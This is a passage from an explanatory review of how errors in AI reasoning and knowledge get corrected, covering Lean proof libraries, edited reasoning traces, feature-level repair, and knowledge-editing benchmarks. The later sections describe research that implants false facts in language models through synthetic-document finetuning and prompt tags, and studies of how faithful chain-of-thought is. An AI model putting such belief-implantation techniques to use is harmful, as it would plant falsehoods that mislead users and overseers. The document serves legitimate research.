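If the second theorem gains a new condition, the theorems that use it may also fail, and the author fixes those that do until the whole library compiles. If the concert budget were a Lean file, it could include a proof that the hire cost equals the number of chairs times $2. That proof would fail if someone corrected the chair count but not the hire cost, while the proof about the parking income would still pass.

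The error messages show where something no longer follows, but a person or an AI system still has to find the repair. Lean also gives no error when a change in meaning leaves every proof valid. If someone corrects a definition, a theorem that uses it may still compile but no longer match the claim in the accompanying paper.

Rechecking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer for an outside opinion on its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the writer ran out of memory trying to compile them. The code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Changing a basic definition in a library of that size could mean redoing most of the work.

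A correction may also fail to reach other projects that depend on the corrected one. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines, based on a standard reference work in algebraic geometry, that other Lean projects can import. These projects usually import a fixed version so that their own code doesn't break without warning, but this means they won't get a correction to the library until somebody updates that version. Permanent tags connect each Lean declaration to the matching passage in the roughly 7,500-page reference, so someone who corrects a lemma in the code can at least find the text that may need the same correction.

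### Errors in the longest human proof

Large human proofs contain errors too, and translating one into Lean can expose them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) concerns the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days.

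Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* as a key theorem in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their version proves it by a different route.

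Because of that alternative route, this error did much less damage than OpenAI's sign error, although far more mathematics depended on the theorem. Once Axiom had a new proof of the same statement, the later parts of the classification could use the theorem as before. OpenAI had no replacement for the construction, so the papers that used it had to be withdrawn.

Each dropped hypothesis was minor on its own, but on paper someone would have had to look up every later use of each affected lemma, possibly in several of the 500 articles. In Lean, the proof compiles only if each use satisfies the restored condition. The complete classification now compiles, so Axiom has settled every use of those lemmas in its version of the proof.

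It hasn't corrected the articles themselves. A group theorist who opens one of the original papers will still find the old argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, or a lemma that lacks a hypothesis it needs. Axiom said it would publish the long list of errata in consultation with experts, and the project's website has a page for them, but readers will have to know that the list exists.

The formal statement of the classification also needs human attention. It relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. The Xena post reports that its author has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. According to the post, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it.

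### Corrections that nobody publishes

OpenAI's corrections were unusually quick and visible. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that its repository would have protocols for revisions and citations, and it recorded the withdrawals in a public log the day after the release. This left other mathematicians little time to build on the three papers. Anyone who follows a link to the repository can see a paper's current status, but someone who downloaded a copy on 6 October may never learn that OpenAI withdrew it.

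Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that journals rarely publish corrections and that many mistakes are known only to specialists, who pass the information on informally. Over several months, Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real. In some cases, a counterexample showed that a theorem was false as stated.

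The sample is small, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Still, all five of its alarms were correct, while tools such as ReasonDiag raise false ones. Castillo-Ramirez also found the alarms quick to check. A mathematician can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 if shown why, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez wrote with a former doctoral student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina. The proof of its Theorem 17 misdescribes a property of certain functions. The error is minor, because the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had noticed it a few months before the AI did, but the published proof remained wrong even after both authors knew about it.

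Castillo-Ramirez wants each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. This would help people who read the paper itself. But a mathematician who relies on a later paper that cites Theorem 17 might still miss the correction, unless somebody also recorded which results use the theorem and whether they need its statement or only a step from its proof.

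## Changing a written step and letting the model continue

Instead of tracking down every use of a faulty step in a model's reasoning trace, a person can change the step, delete everything after it and have the model write the rest again. If the model uses the new step as it should, the correction reaches whatever depends on it without anyone having to draw a dependency graph.

Researchers have mostly tested whether models use a changed step by putting an error into a sound trace, rather than correcting a flawed one, and checking whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a language model write a mistaken version of one step, replaced the original step with it, and let the tested model continue to an answer. If the answer stayed the same, the written reasoning had probably not determined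 it. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

Changing a sentence, unlike deleting one, leaves no gap for the model to fill, so the model has to use the new sentence, contradict it or ignore it. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a milder intervention that changes no steps. It cuts a trace at set points and gives each partial trace to the same model or a different one, to measure how likely each possible answer has become.

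### What happens to an inserted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a version of the experiment on three small open models. Most of their results come from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The other two were Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1.

They kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. In school arithmetic, they changed a number or swapped an operation. In the other tasks, they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right answer, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or denied a fact.

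In one example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the altered step changes the 3 to 7, for a total of 12. A model that ignores the alteration writes that she has 8 apples, without comment. A model that corrects it writes something like "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", and a model that carries it forward answers 12. The table gives Gemma's rates of these three responses on GSM8K (school math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and college subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles).

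| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma carried more errors forward on the tasks it found harder. Comparing the tasks is not entirely fair, because only the school arithmetic had altered numbers. The MMLU subjects are better evidence, since they share a format and a set of alterations. Gemma normally gets 93% of the high-school psychology questions right, and it carried 7.5% of the inserted errors forward there. In college mathematics, where it normally gets 36% right, it carried 52.2% forward.

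Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Text alterations on school arithmetic carried forward 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers on a harder arithmetic task carried forward 64.5% of the time. Using a statistical model of all the results, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration. Those figures understate the effect of the kind of alteration, because text alterations on the same hard arithmetic task carried forward 18.6% of the time, less than a third of the rate for altered numbers. On logic and counting puzzles, altered numbers did slightly less damage than altered text, probably because the later steps seldom used those numbers. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a change spreads further when later steps depend on what changed.

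The size of the error hardly mattered. On the hard arithmetic task, adding 1 to a number misled the model 68.1% of the time, and more than doubling the number misled it 64.5% of the time. Its position mattered more. Across all tasks, 33.5% of early alterations carried forward, compared with 22.5% of late ones, partly because late alterations had fewer steps left to affect.

The split between ignoring and correcting is much less certain than the table suggests. A language model assigned these labels, and among continuations that reached the right answer, the share it labelled as ignoring the alteration ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. In one disputed case, the altered step states that "not true" evaluates to true, and the continuation then uses the right value, false, without mentioning the claim. Under the main instructions, the labelling model counts this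 as a correction. Two people who labelled 500 continuations counted such cases as ignoring the alteration, so the true correction rates are probably lower than the table shows.

The two annotators always agreed with each other on whether an error had carried forward. In a small random sample, they found carried-forward errors in 24% of the continuations for BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest tasks, compared with 44% under the published labels, because the scoring software had marked some right answers wrong. The rates in the same sample were 15% for MMLU and zero for school arithmetic. Errors still seem to carry forward more often on harder tasks, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

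Llama followed the same pattern with higher rates, from 12.4% on school arithmetic to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. The DeepSeek model carried errors forward far less often (5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the three sets), even though it normally got fewer of the school arithmetic problems right than the other two. Jia and Mu think it learned in training to check its own work, which may be right. But they altered the tidy steps that this model writes after it has finished reasoning, so if the earlier reasoning was still in the text, the model could have copied the right number from there.

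### Would a correction fare any better?

Jia and Mu list edited reasoning among the real situations that their experiment is meant to imitate. The results for school arithmetic are worrying for anyone who plans to edit a step. If Gemma can write "8 apples" after a line that gives 12, it can evidently reach the answer without using that line. When the model's own calculation is wrong, it could equally fail to use a corrected line. In the concert budget, the hire cost might then stay at $340 even after someone restores the 180 chairs.

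There are also reasons to expect corrections to take effect more often than inserted errors. An inserted error conflicts with the question, which gives the model a reason to reject it that it wouldn't have with a true correction. Jia and Mu also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas people correct traces that went wrong. Those traces come more often from hard tasks, where the model tends to follow what is written. We therefore can't infer from Jia and Mu's rates how often a correction would take effect.

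A direct test would start with traces that end in wrong answers, replace the faulty step with a correct one and count how many answers become right. It would also need a comparison group in which the model restarts from just before the faulty step without help, because models often succeed on a second try.

The wording of a correction may matter too. When Jia and Mu inserted sentences such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into Llama's working on school arithmetic problems, the model wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it took the sentence as the final answer. A treasurer who typed "the profit is definitely $840" into the concert budget might not get a revised budget.

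*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserts corrections while a model is reasoning. The system pauses the model after each paragraph, picks out the factual claims that bear on the question and searches a collection of documents for evidence. If a claim is wrong, a second model corrects it, changing as few words as possible, and the reasoning model continues from the corrected paragraph. If the claims are right or the evidence is irrelevant, the system leaves the paragraph unchanged.

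In their main example, a model is asked for the date of birth of a film's director. It names the wrong director, Jim Abrahams, and then gives February 25, 1940 as the date. A checker that waits until the model has finished can replace the name but leaves the date unchanged, which is the same kind of partial repair as the $860 profit. The system instead corrects the name before the model looks for a date, so no later step has inherited the error.

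Xu and colleagues report that the system substantially outperformed the alternatives on questions that require several facts. This is the best sign here that models can use an inserted correction, but it is indirect, because the accuracy of the final answers also depends on whether the system noticed the error and found the right fact. The method also works only forwards. If a document found at the tenth paragraph contradicts the third, the system doesn't go back to correct the third, which has already passed its check.

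### Repair inside the network

Someone with full access to a model can try to change its computation instead of its text. Zhao and colleagues did this with circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), which they tested on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced some of the model's components with substitutes that do nearly the same job using a small number of features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.

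For every written step, CRV traces which features influenced the model's output and how they influenced one another. It reduces the resulting graph to a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. A classifier trained on labeled steps then uses these numbers to estimate whether the step is wrong.

When CRV scored one wrong and one correct step from artificial arithmetic problems, it gave the wrong one the higher error score 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative. On GSM8K, the figures were 70.2% and 62.6%. The GSM8K result is too weak for practical use, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. A classifier trained only on the artificial arithmetic did little better than chance on GSM8K, at 57.0%, so each kind of task seems to need its own training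 data. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

In one repaired example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers found a strongly active feature associated with multiplying. They ran the model again up to that point and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

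The other expression was −(5 + 4 × 9). The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

Zhao and colleagues show only these two repairs and rightly call them a proof of concept. One needed less multiplication and the other needed more, so the flag alone isn't enough to decide what to change. Someone had to look at the expression and know what the model should have done next. An overseer who knows that could also type the right step into the trace. The examples don't compare how often the two methods work, which would be especially useful to know for tasks where models tend to ignore the text.

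Jia and Mu tried a more general method, with much less success. They looked for directions in Gemma's internal activity that distinguished the three responses to an inserted error, then pushed the model along them. Pushing along one direction had almost no effect. With eight directions at the strongest setting, the model's behaviour changed in 14 of the 57 continuations that had carried an error forward. Detecting from a model's activity that it is following an error therefore doesn't guarantee being able to stop it.

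Both repairs by Zhao and colleagues rely on the model to carry the correction through, as an edit to the text does. The researchers changed one feature, and the model rewrote every line from there. The examples were very short, and each rewritten line depended on the repaired step, so the model had no unrelated lines to disturb.

### Patching a proof or starting again

An editor who keeps most of an argument may also keep its errors. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The problem is about the positive whole numbers that are not squares: 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and so on. The task is to prove in Lean that the *n*th of these equals *n* plus the square root of *n*, rounded to the nearest whole number. For *n* = 7, the square root is about 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the seventh number is 7 + 3 = 10.

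A workable proof divides the values of *n* into blocks in which the square root of *n* rounds to the same integer *k*. Each block runs from *k*² − *k* + 1 to *k*² + *k*. For *k* = 2, the block runs from 3 to 6, and the corresponding non-squares are 5, 6, 7 and 8.

Another system, Goedel-Prover-V2, tried to prove the theorem and then to correct its attempt using Lean's error messages. One of the two failed attempts relies on facts about rounding but puts the placeholder "sorry" where their proofs should be. The other checks the cases up to 16 and then tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that *n* is greater than 16, which can't work because there are numbers greater than 16. Leang and colleagues report that self-correction kept returning to a flawed chain of lemmas, while independent new attempts found a valid proof with the same amount of computation.

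This is a weakness of repairing an argument wherever the checker reports an error. Lean's messages identify exactly which line fails, but when the plan is bad, that line may be a reasonable attempt to carry it out. The model can keep repairing the line without revising the plan.

The table compares the two approaches on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, because one theorem can't show which is better in general. Each self-correcting attempt includes up to two further rounds in which the model revises its proof, while each plain attempt is a fresh start.

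| System | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, plain | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correcting | 32 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correcting | 184 | 86 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, plain | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, plain | 64 | 59 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, plain | 1,024 | 88 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, plain | 2,048 | 93 |

For the same model and the same number of attempts, self-correction clearly helped, raising the total from 43 to 57. But each of those attempts costs more. Leang and colleagues estimate the work needed to write *a* tokens after an input of *m* tokens as

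*ma* + *a*(*a* + 1)/2,

because the model refers back to everything before each new token. A fresh start has an input of about 285 tokens. The later rounds of self-correction have inputs of around 8,000, since they include the earlier proof, and the model also writes more in them. By this measure, a self-correcting attempt with all three rounds costs about as much as six fresh starts.

Leang and colleagues use the measure to compare 184 self-correcting attempts with 1,024 fresh starts, which take roughly equal computation and solve nearly the same number of problems (86 and 88). At smaller budgets, the same measure favours fresh starts more. The 32 self-correcting attempts that solved 57 problems would have taken about as much computation as 190 fresh starts, and Pythagoras-Prover solved 59 problems with 64. The measure is rough and ignores several ways of saving computation. Pythagoras-Prover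 is also a somewhat better prover than Goedel-Prover-V2 when neither corrects itself, so the method can't account for all of the advantage.

On MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, self-correction raised the larger Goedel-Prover-V2's score by 2.3 percentage points with 32 attempts but only 0.8 with 1,024. This fits the idea that enough fresh attempts make up for the lack of self-correction, but the model was already solving more than 90% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, so it had little room to improve.

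Fresh starts are attractive here because Lean can check a thousand complete proofs and discard the bad ones. An overseer reviewing a business plan has no such automatic check. If the model writes a new plan from scratch, people's checking of the old one is largely wasted, and the new plan may have errors that the old one didn't. Local repair keeps the work that people have already checked. It makes most sense when the plan is sound and the mistake is a slip, as in the concert budget, where the method of estimating the profit was fine but 12 × 15 was calculated incorrectly.

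### Hippo

Displays that only diagnose errors, such as ReasonDiag, leave the user to make the correction elsewhere. Other interfaces let people edit the reasoning directly. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype for personal decisions without a single right answer, such as where to travel over spring break. GPT-4o divides the reasoning model's text into topics and sub-topics, which Hippo displays as a tree that grows while the user watches.

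In Hippo, the user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any node, grow a new branch from a prompt, or collapse a branch into a summary. Hippo also pauses when the model needs information about the user, who can answer or skip the question. An early prototype paused at every node for confirmation, but this demanded too much attention and people quickly lost patience. Any plan in which a person approves each step of a long argument may have the same problem.

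When the user is satisfied with the tree, the system writes a response based on it. Pointing at a sentence in the response highlights the nodes connected to it. The user can also edit the tree again and update the response.

An edit therefore changes one node and then the response. It may not change everything it should, because the tree's branches represent topics instead of dependencies. Suppose a traveller changes a budget from $2,000 to $500 in a branch about money, but a node in the branch about beaches still recommends a $1,500 resort. The recommendation depends on the budget, but the tree doesn't link them. If the traveller doesn't notice the conflict, the model has to write its response from a contradictory tree, and it may or may not drop the resort.

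Deleting a branch causes the opposite problem. The sub-topics go with it, including any fact that another branch relies on.

In a study with 16 participants, Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a simpler interface that also allowed editing. Participants reported significantly more control over the reasoning with Hippo, said they understood it better and were more aware of its assumptions. They were also more confident in their final decisions. These measures are reasonable when a decision has no right answer, but confidence is weak evidence that an edit had the right effect. Participants in the logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, for example, were overconfident.

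### Criticality

Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, controlled more tightly what each part of the reasoning passes on. Their system helps people make decisions based on a long report. It writes its reasoning as a fixed series of parts: goal, key questions, assumptions, points of view, concepts, comparison of the options, insights and implications, followed by a summary.

The user can edit each part before the system writes the next. The system looks in the report for evidence about each item and switches off items that the evidence contradicts or barely supports. The user can switch any item on or off, and only items that are on go into the later parts.

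Chang and colleagues describe a computer science student who uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a speciality. The system switches off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, because one chart in the report weakly contradicts it. The student thinks the assumption is true of his situation and switches it back on, so the system's later reasoning includes it.

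The comparison of options works more like a spreadsheet. Each option has a score on each criterion, and the user gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores. If one career scores 8 for salary and 3 for speed of learning, with weights of 5 and 2, its total is 46. Raising the second weight to 10 increases the total to 70, and the system then reorders the options. A change to a weight always carries through correctly, because a formula recalculates the totals and the individual scores stay the same.

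The written parts have no such guarantee. A language model generates them from everything that is still switched on, so removing one assumption could also change insights unrelated to it. The rule about switched-off items applies only to what the system writes afterwards. If a reader doubts an assumption near the top only after reading the final summary, several existing parts may already rely on it, and the safest course is to regenerate them all.

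In a study with 13 participants, each person made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, writing a rationale for each. Many preferred Criticality and found it easier to steer. Raters who didn't know which system had been used judged the Criticality rationales to be better. This is stronger evidence than the participants' own opinions, but the systems differ in many ways, so the editing may not be the reason. A good rationale may also rest partly on an assumption its author has since rejected, and a rater who sees only the rationale couldn't tell.

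### Which steps should the model write again?

In these methods, position determines what the model regenerates. After an edit to a trace, the model rewrites everything that follows. In Hippo, it rewrites the nodes the user picks and then the response, and in Criticality, it writes the later parts. A model continuing the concert budget from the corrected chair count would therefore rewrite the parking income, even though the correction should not change it.

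None of the results so far measures how often regeneration alters unrelated steps like this one. Final answers, finished proofs, rationales and people's ratings can all look fine even if unrelated steps have changed, and they can look bad for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit. Researchers would have to compare the old and new versions step by step. They would also need a control in which the model regenerates the same passage without an edit, because models often change the wording, and sometimes the calculations, on a second attempt.

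A person could instead keep every step that, according to the dependency graph, doesn't depend on the corrected one, and ask the model to rewrite only the steps that do. This would preserve the parking income and leave less new text to check. But if the graph is missing an arrow, this method will also preserve an inherited error, such as the $340 hire cost.

It may be better to let the model rewrite everything and then use the graph to decide what to inspect. If the parking income has changed although the graph shows no path to it, either the model made a needless change or the graph is missing an arrow. If the hire cost is still $340 although an arrow leads to it from the chair count, the model probably ignored the correction. The overseer can notice either problem by comparing two versions of a line and asking why it did or didn't change, even if they couldn't write the budget themselves.

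## Changing a fact and testing what follows from it

A reasoning chain can also go wrong because the model has learned a fact incorrectly. Editing the written step repairs that chain, but the model may repeat the error in later answers. Researchers have therefore tried to change the fact in the model itself and then tested whether the model's other answers change to match.

Suppose a model has to accept that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Tokyo.

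| Question about the tower | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Japan |
| Which time zone is it in? | Central European Time | Japan Standard Time |
| Who was its architect? | Stephen Sauvestre | Stephen Sauvestre |

A model that still answers "France" has revised too little, and one that names a Japanese architect has revised too much.

### Editing the weights or stating the fact

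One way to change the fact is to edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A method called ROME changes the weights in one layer so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Tokyo". The change lasts across conversations. But the model was probably trained on many sentences that place the tower in France, and it may have learned that as a separate fact. Unlike a truth maintenance system, it has no explicit record that the tower's country depends on its city. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that a few training steps on one sentence are just more practice at predicting the next word, so there is little reason to expect the model to revise everything else sensibly.

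The other way is to state the new fact in the prompt, so the model can combine it with what it learned about Tokyo in training. However, the model's weights still favour Paris, which conflicts with the prompt, and the change lasts only for that conversation.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared these approaches with a benchmark called RippleEdits. It has 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. (The abstract gives 5,000, but the three subsets add up to 4,000.)

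The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower, city, Paris". For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. If a person's mother changes, for example, their siblings and aunts may change too. The researchers used relations outside the list for questions whose answers should stay the same, such as the one about the architect.

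Other questions combine the edited fact with a related fact, use another name for the subject, or check that adding a sibling doesn't erase the existing ones. Cohen and colleagues scored a question only if the model had known the relevant facts beforehand and the edit had worked.

The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. Stating the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", generally worked better. On randomly chosen facts, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.7% with ROME and 82.5% with the prompt. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, it scored 38.9% with ROME and 69.6% with the prompt. ROME therefore damaged most of the unrelated facts about the subject that were tested in the benchmark.

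In 200 of its failures with ROME, LLaMA gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It declined to answer in 45% and gave another wrong answer in the rest. With the prompt, 71% of the failures were refusals such as "unknown".

Scores on RippleEdits are hard to compare between methods because each method is tested only on the edits it made successfully. A method that makes only the easy edits could score higher than one that also makes hard ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits were left to test, depending on the model and method.

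### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains, with two to four facts each. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from the film to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar, then to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Since Watt worked for the university, the correct answer becomes Beijing.

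Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model could recall each edited fact, recall every fact in the chain, and answer the full question. They worded each question in three ways and accepted a right answer to any of them. Even so, after editing with ROME, GPT-J answered only 7.4% of the full questions, although it could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the questions with their original answers. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score after editing to 19.9%, so some of the failures came from failing to combine the facts.

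Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list. The model splits the question into smaller ones and checks each draft answer against the list before going on. It might first answer that Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, find the edit that names James Watt instead, and then ask who employed Watt. This did much better than editing the weights, probably because the model corrects each answer before a later step uses it.

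*DeepEdit* (2024) found errors in 998 of the 3,000 cases in a widely used subset of the benchmark, where edits made for one question changed the right answer to another. These errors matter when a method stores all the edits together, as MeLLo can, but they don't affect the GPT-J scores above, which come from editing for one question at a time. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024.

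Weight editing has improved since then. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents a method that adjusts related facts together. On 200 MQuAKE cases, it beat the strongest earlier method by 9.4%, with its largest lead on chains of four facts. But this test only required the model to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is easier than producing the new answer.

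Damage to other facts is still a problem. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact turned right answers into wrong ones up to five links away, and that long-range damage was more persistent in larger models. RippleEdits covers only facts within two links, so it would miss much of this damage.

### Withdrawing a conclusion and keeping one

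In these benchmarks, somebody replaces one fact with another. New information can also weaken the support for a conclusion without supplying a replacement. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested this with a dataset called Belief-R. In one example, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she does have one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then gets one of two further premises:

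- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The first is a reminder that the library might close, so the expected answer changes to "she may or may not study late". The second gives her another reason to study, so the original conclusion should still hold.

Wilie and colleagues had GPT-4 models write premises from a collection of everyday causes and effects, and had five people judge what followed from them. They kept only the questions on which at least four of the five agreed, about 65% of the total. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on conclusions it should withdraw and its accuracy on conclusions it should keep.

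The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, which is what a model would score by always keeping its conclusion or by always answering "may or may not". Most of the smaller models almost never withdrew a conclusion. Larger models did so more often, but they weren't much better at telling when to do it, and those that did well when a conclusion should be withdrawn typically did badly when it should be kept. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

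The expected answers are debatable, though. The question asks what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true. In formal logic, the essay is enough to conclude that the woman will study late, and the sentence about opening hours doesn't change that. Wilie and colleagues expect models to withdraw the conclusion, which is the more natural reading and the one most people chose in the 1989 psychology experiment that inspired the test. A model that kept the conclusion despite the opening hours may therefore have followed the instructions more literally than the researchers intended. But neither reading supports withdrawing the conclusion because of the textbooks, as some models did.

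*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* avoids the ambiguity by explicitly withdrawing a premise. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if none has priority. Suppose B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. After a withdrawal of B's priority, B should still win on score, just as the museum trip could go ahead because of the phone call. The table gives average accuracy after a withdrawal for ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

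| Task | Answer should stay | Same, with brief reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Following events in a story (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic in ordinary language (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Deductions from rules (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

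The first row is the clearest, because every model chose the right candidate before the withdrawal. Some models seemed to treat the loss of priority as a disqualification and picked the better of the other two candidates. The models differed widely around the average. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17.1% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91.1% of the time.

Many small models in Belief-R kept their conclusions when they should have revised them, while these models often dropped theirs too easily. The wording may explain the difference, since an explicit withdrawal suggests that something should change, unlike an extra premise.

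When the answer should have stayed the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Training them on examples of each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But training on the candidate task alone raised it by at most 6 points on the other tasks, so the models may mostly have learned that one task's pattern.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

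A model can repeat a new fact and draw conclusions from it, but drop it as soon as somebody objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They tried prompting, direct weight editing, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true.

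One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). Without mentioning the temperature, the researchers asked the models for smart oven code, safety advice for a bakery and an estimate of the bakery's equipment costs. Prompted models and those trained on documents usually gave answers that were consistent with the false fact. Directly edited models did so much less often.

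The prompted models often abandoned the fact when challenged, but those trained on documents usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model. Training was less effective for facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

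More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. In one trace, its output included the point that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. This persistence helps when the implanted fact is a true correction, but it also means that a model can keep a deeply learned mistake despite a valid objection.

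In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two approaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a special tag stating its false fact, so that the model would learn to accept whatever the tag contained. After training on 10,000 facts, the model accepted new facts in the tag 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It could still be persuaded to abandon a fact more easily than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

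The 9% figure is low partly because an answer counted as a failure if the model used the fact but mentioned that it came from the prompt. That rule makes sense for the researchers, who want to create convincing test conditions. But the mention would be useful to someone correcting an argument, because it shows which conclusions to revisit if the fact turns out to be wrong.

These experiments mostly replace truths with falsehoods, while an overseer usually wants to correct a mistake. Hase and colleagues point to earlier evidence that implanting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so the results may overstate how well real corrections work.

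### What should change when one fact changes?

Hase and colleagues also object that a single changed fact often doesn't determine what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. If it learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it can't infer the new address from that. If a benchmark accepts only one answer to such a question, its designers need to justify that answer.

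The objection applies even to the Eiffel Tower. "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo" could mean that engineers moved it there last year, in which case its architect stays the same. It could also mean that the tower has always been there, in which case nobody built it for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris and its architect may well have been someone else. The last row of the table above is based on the first reading.

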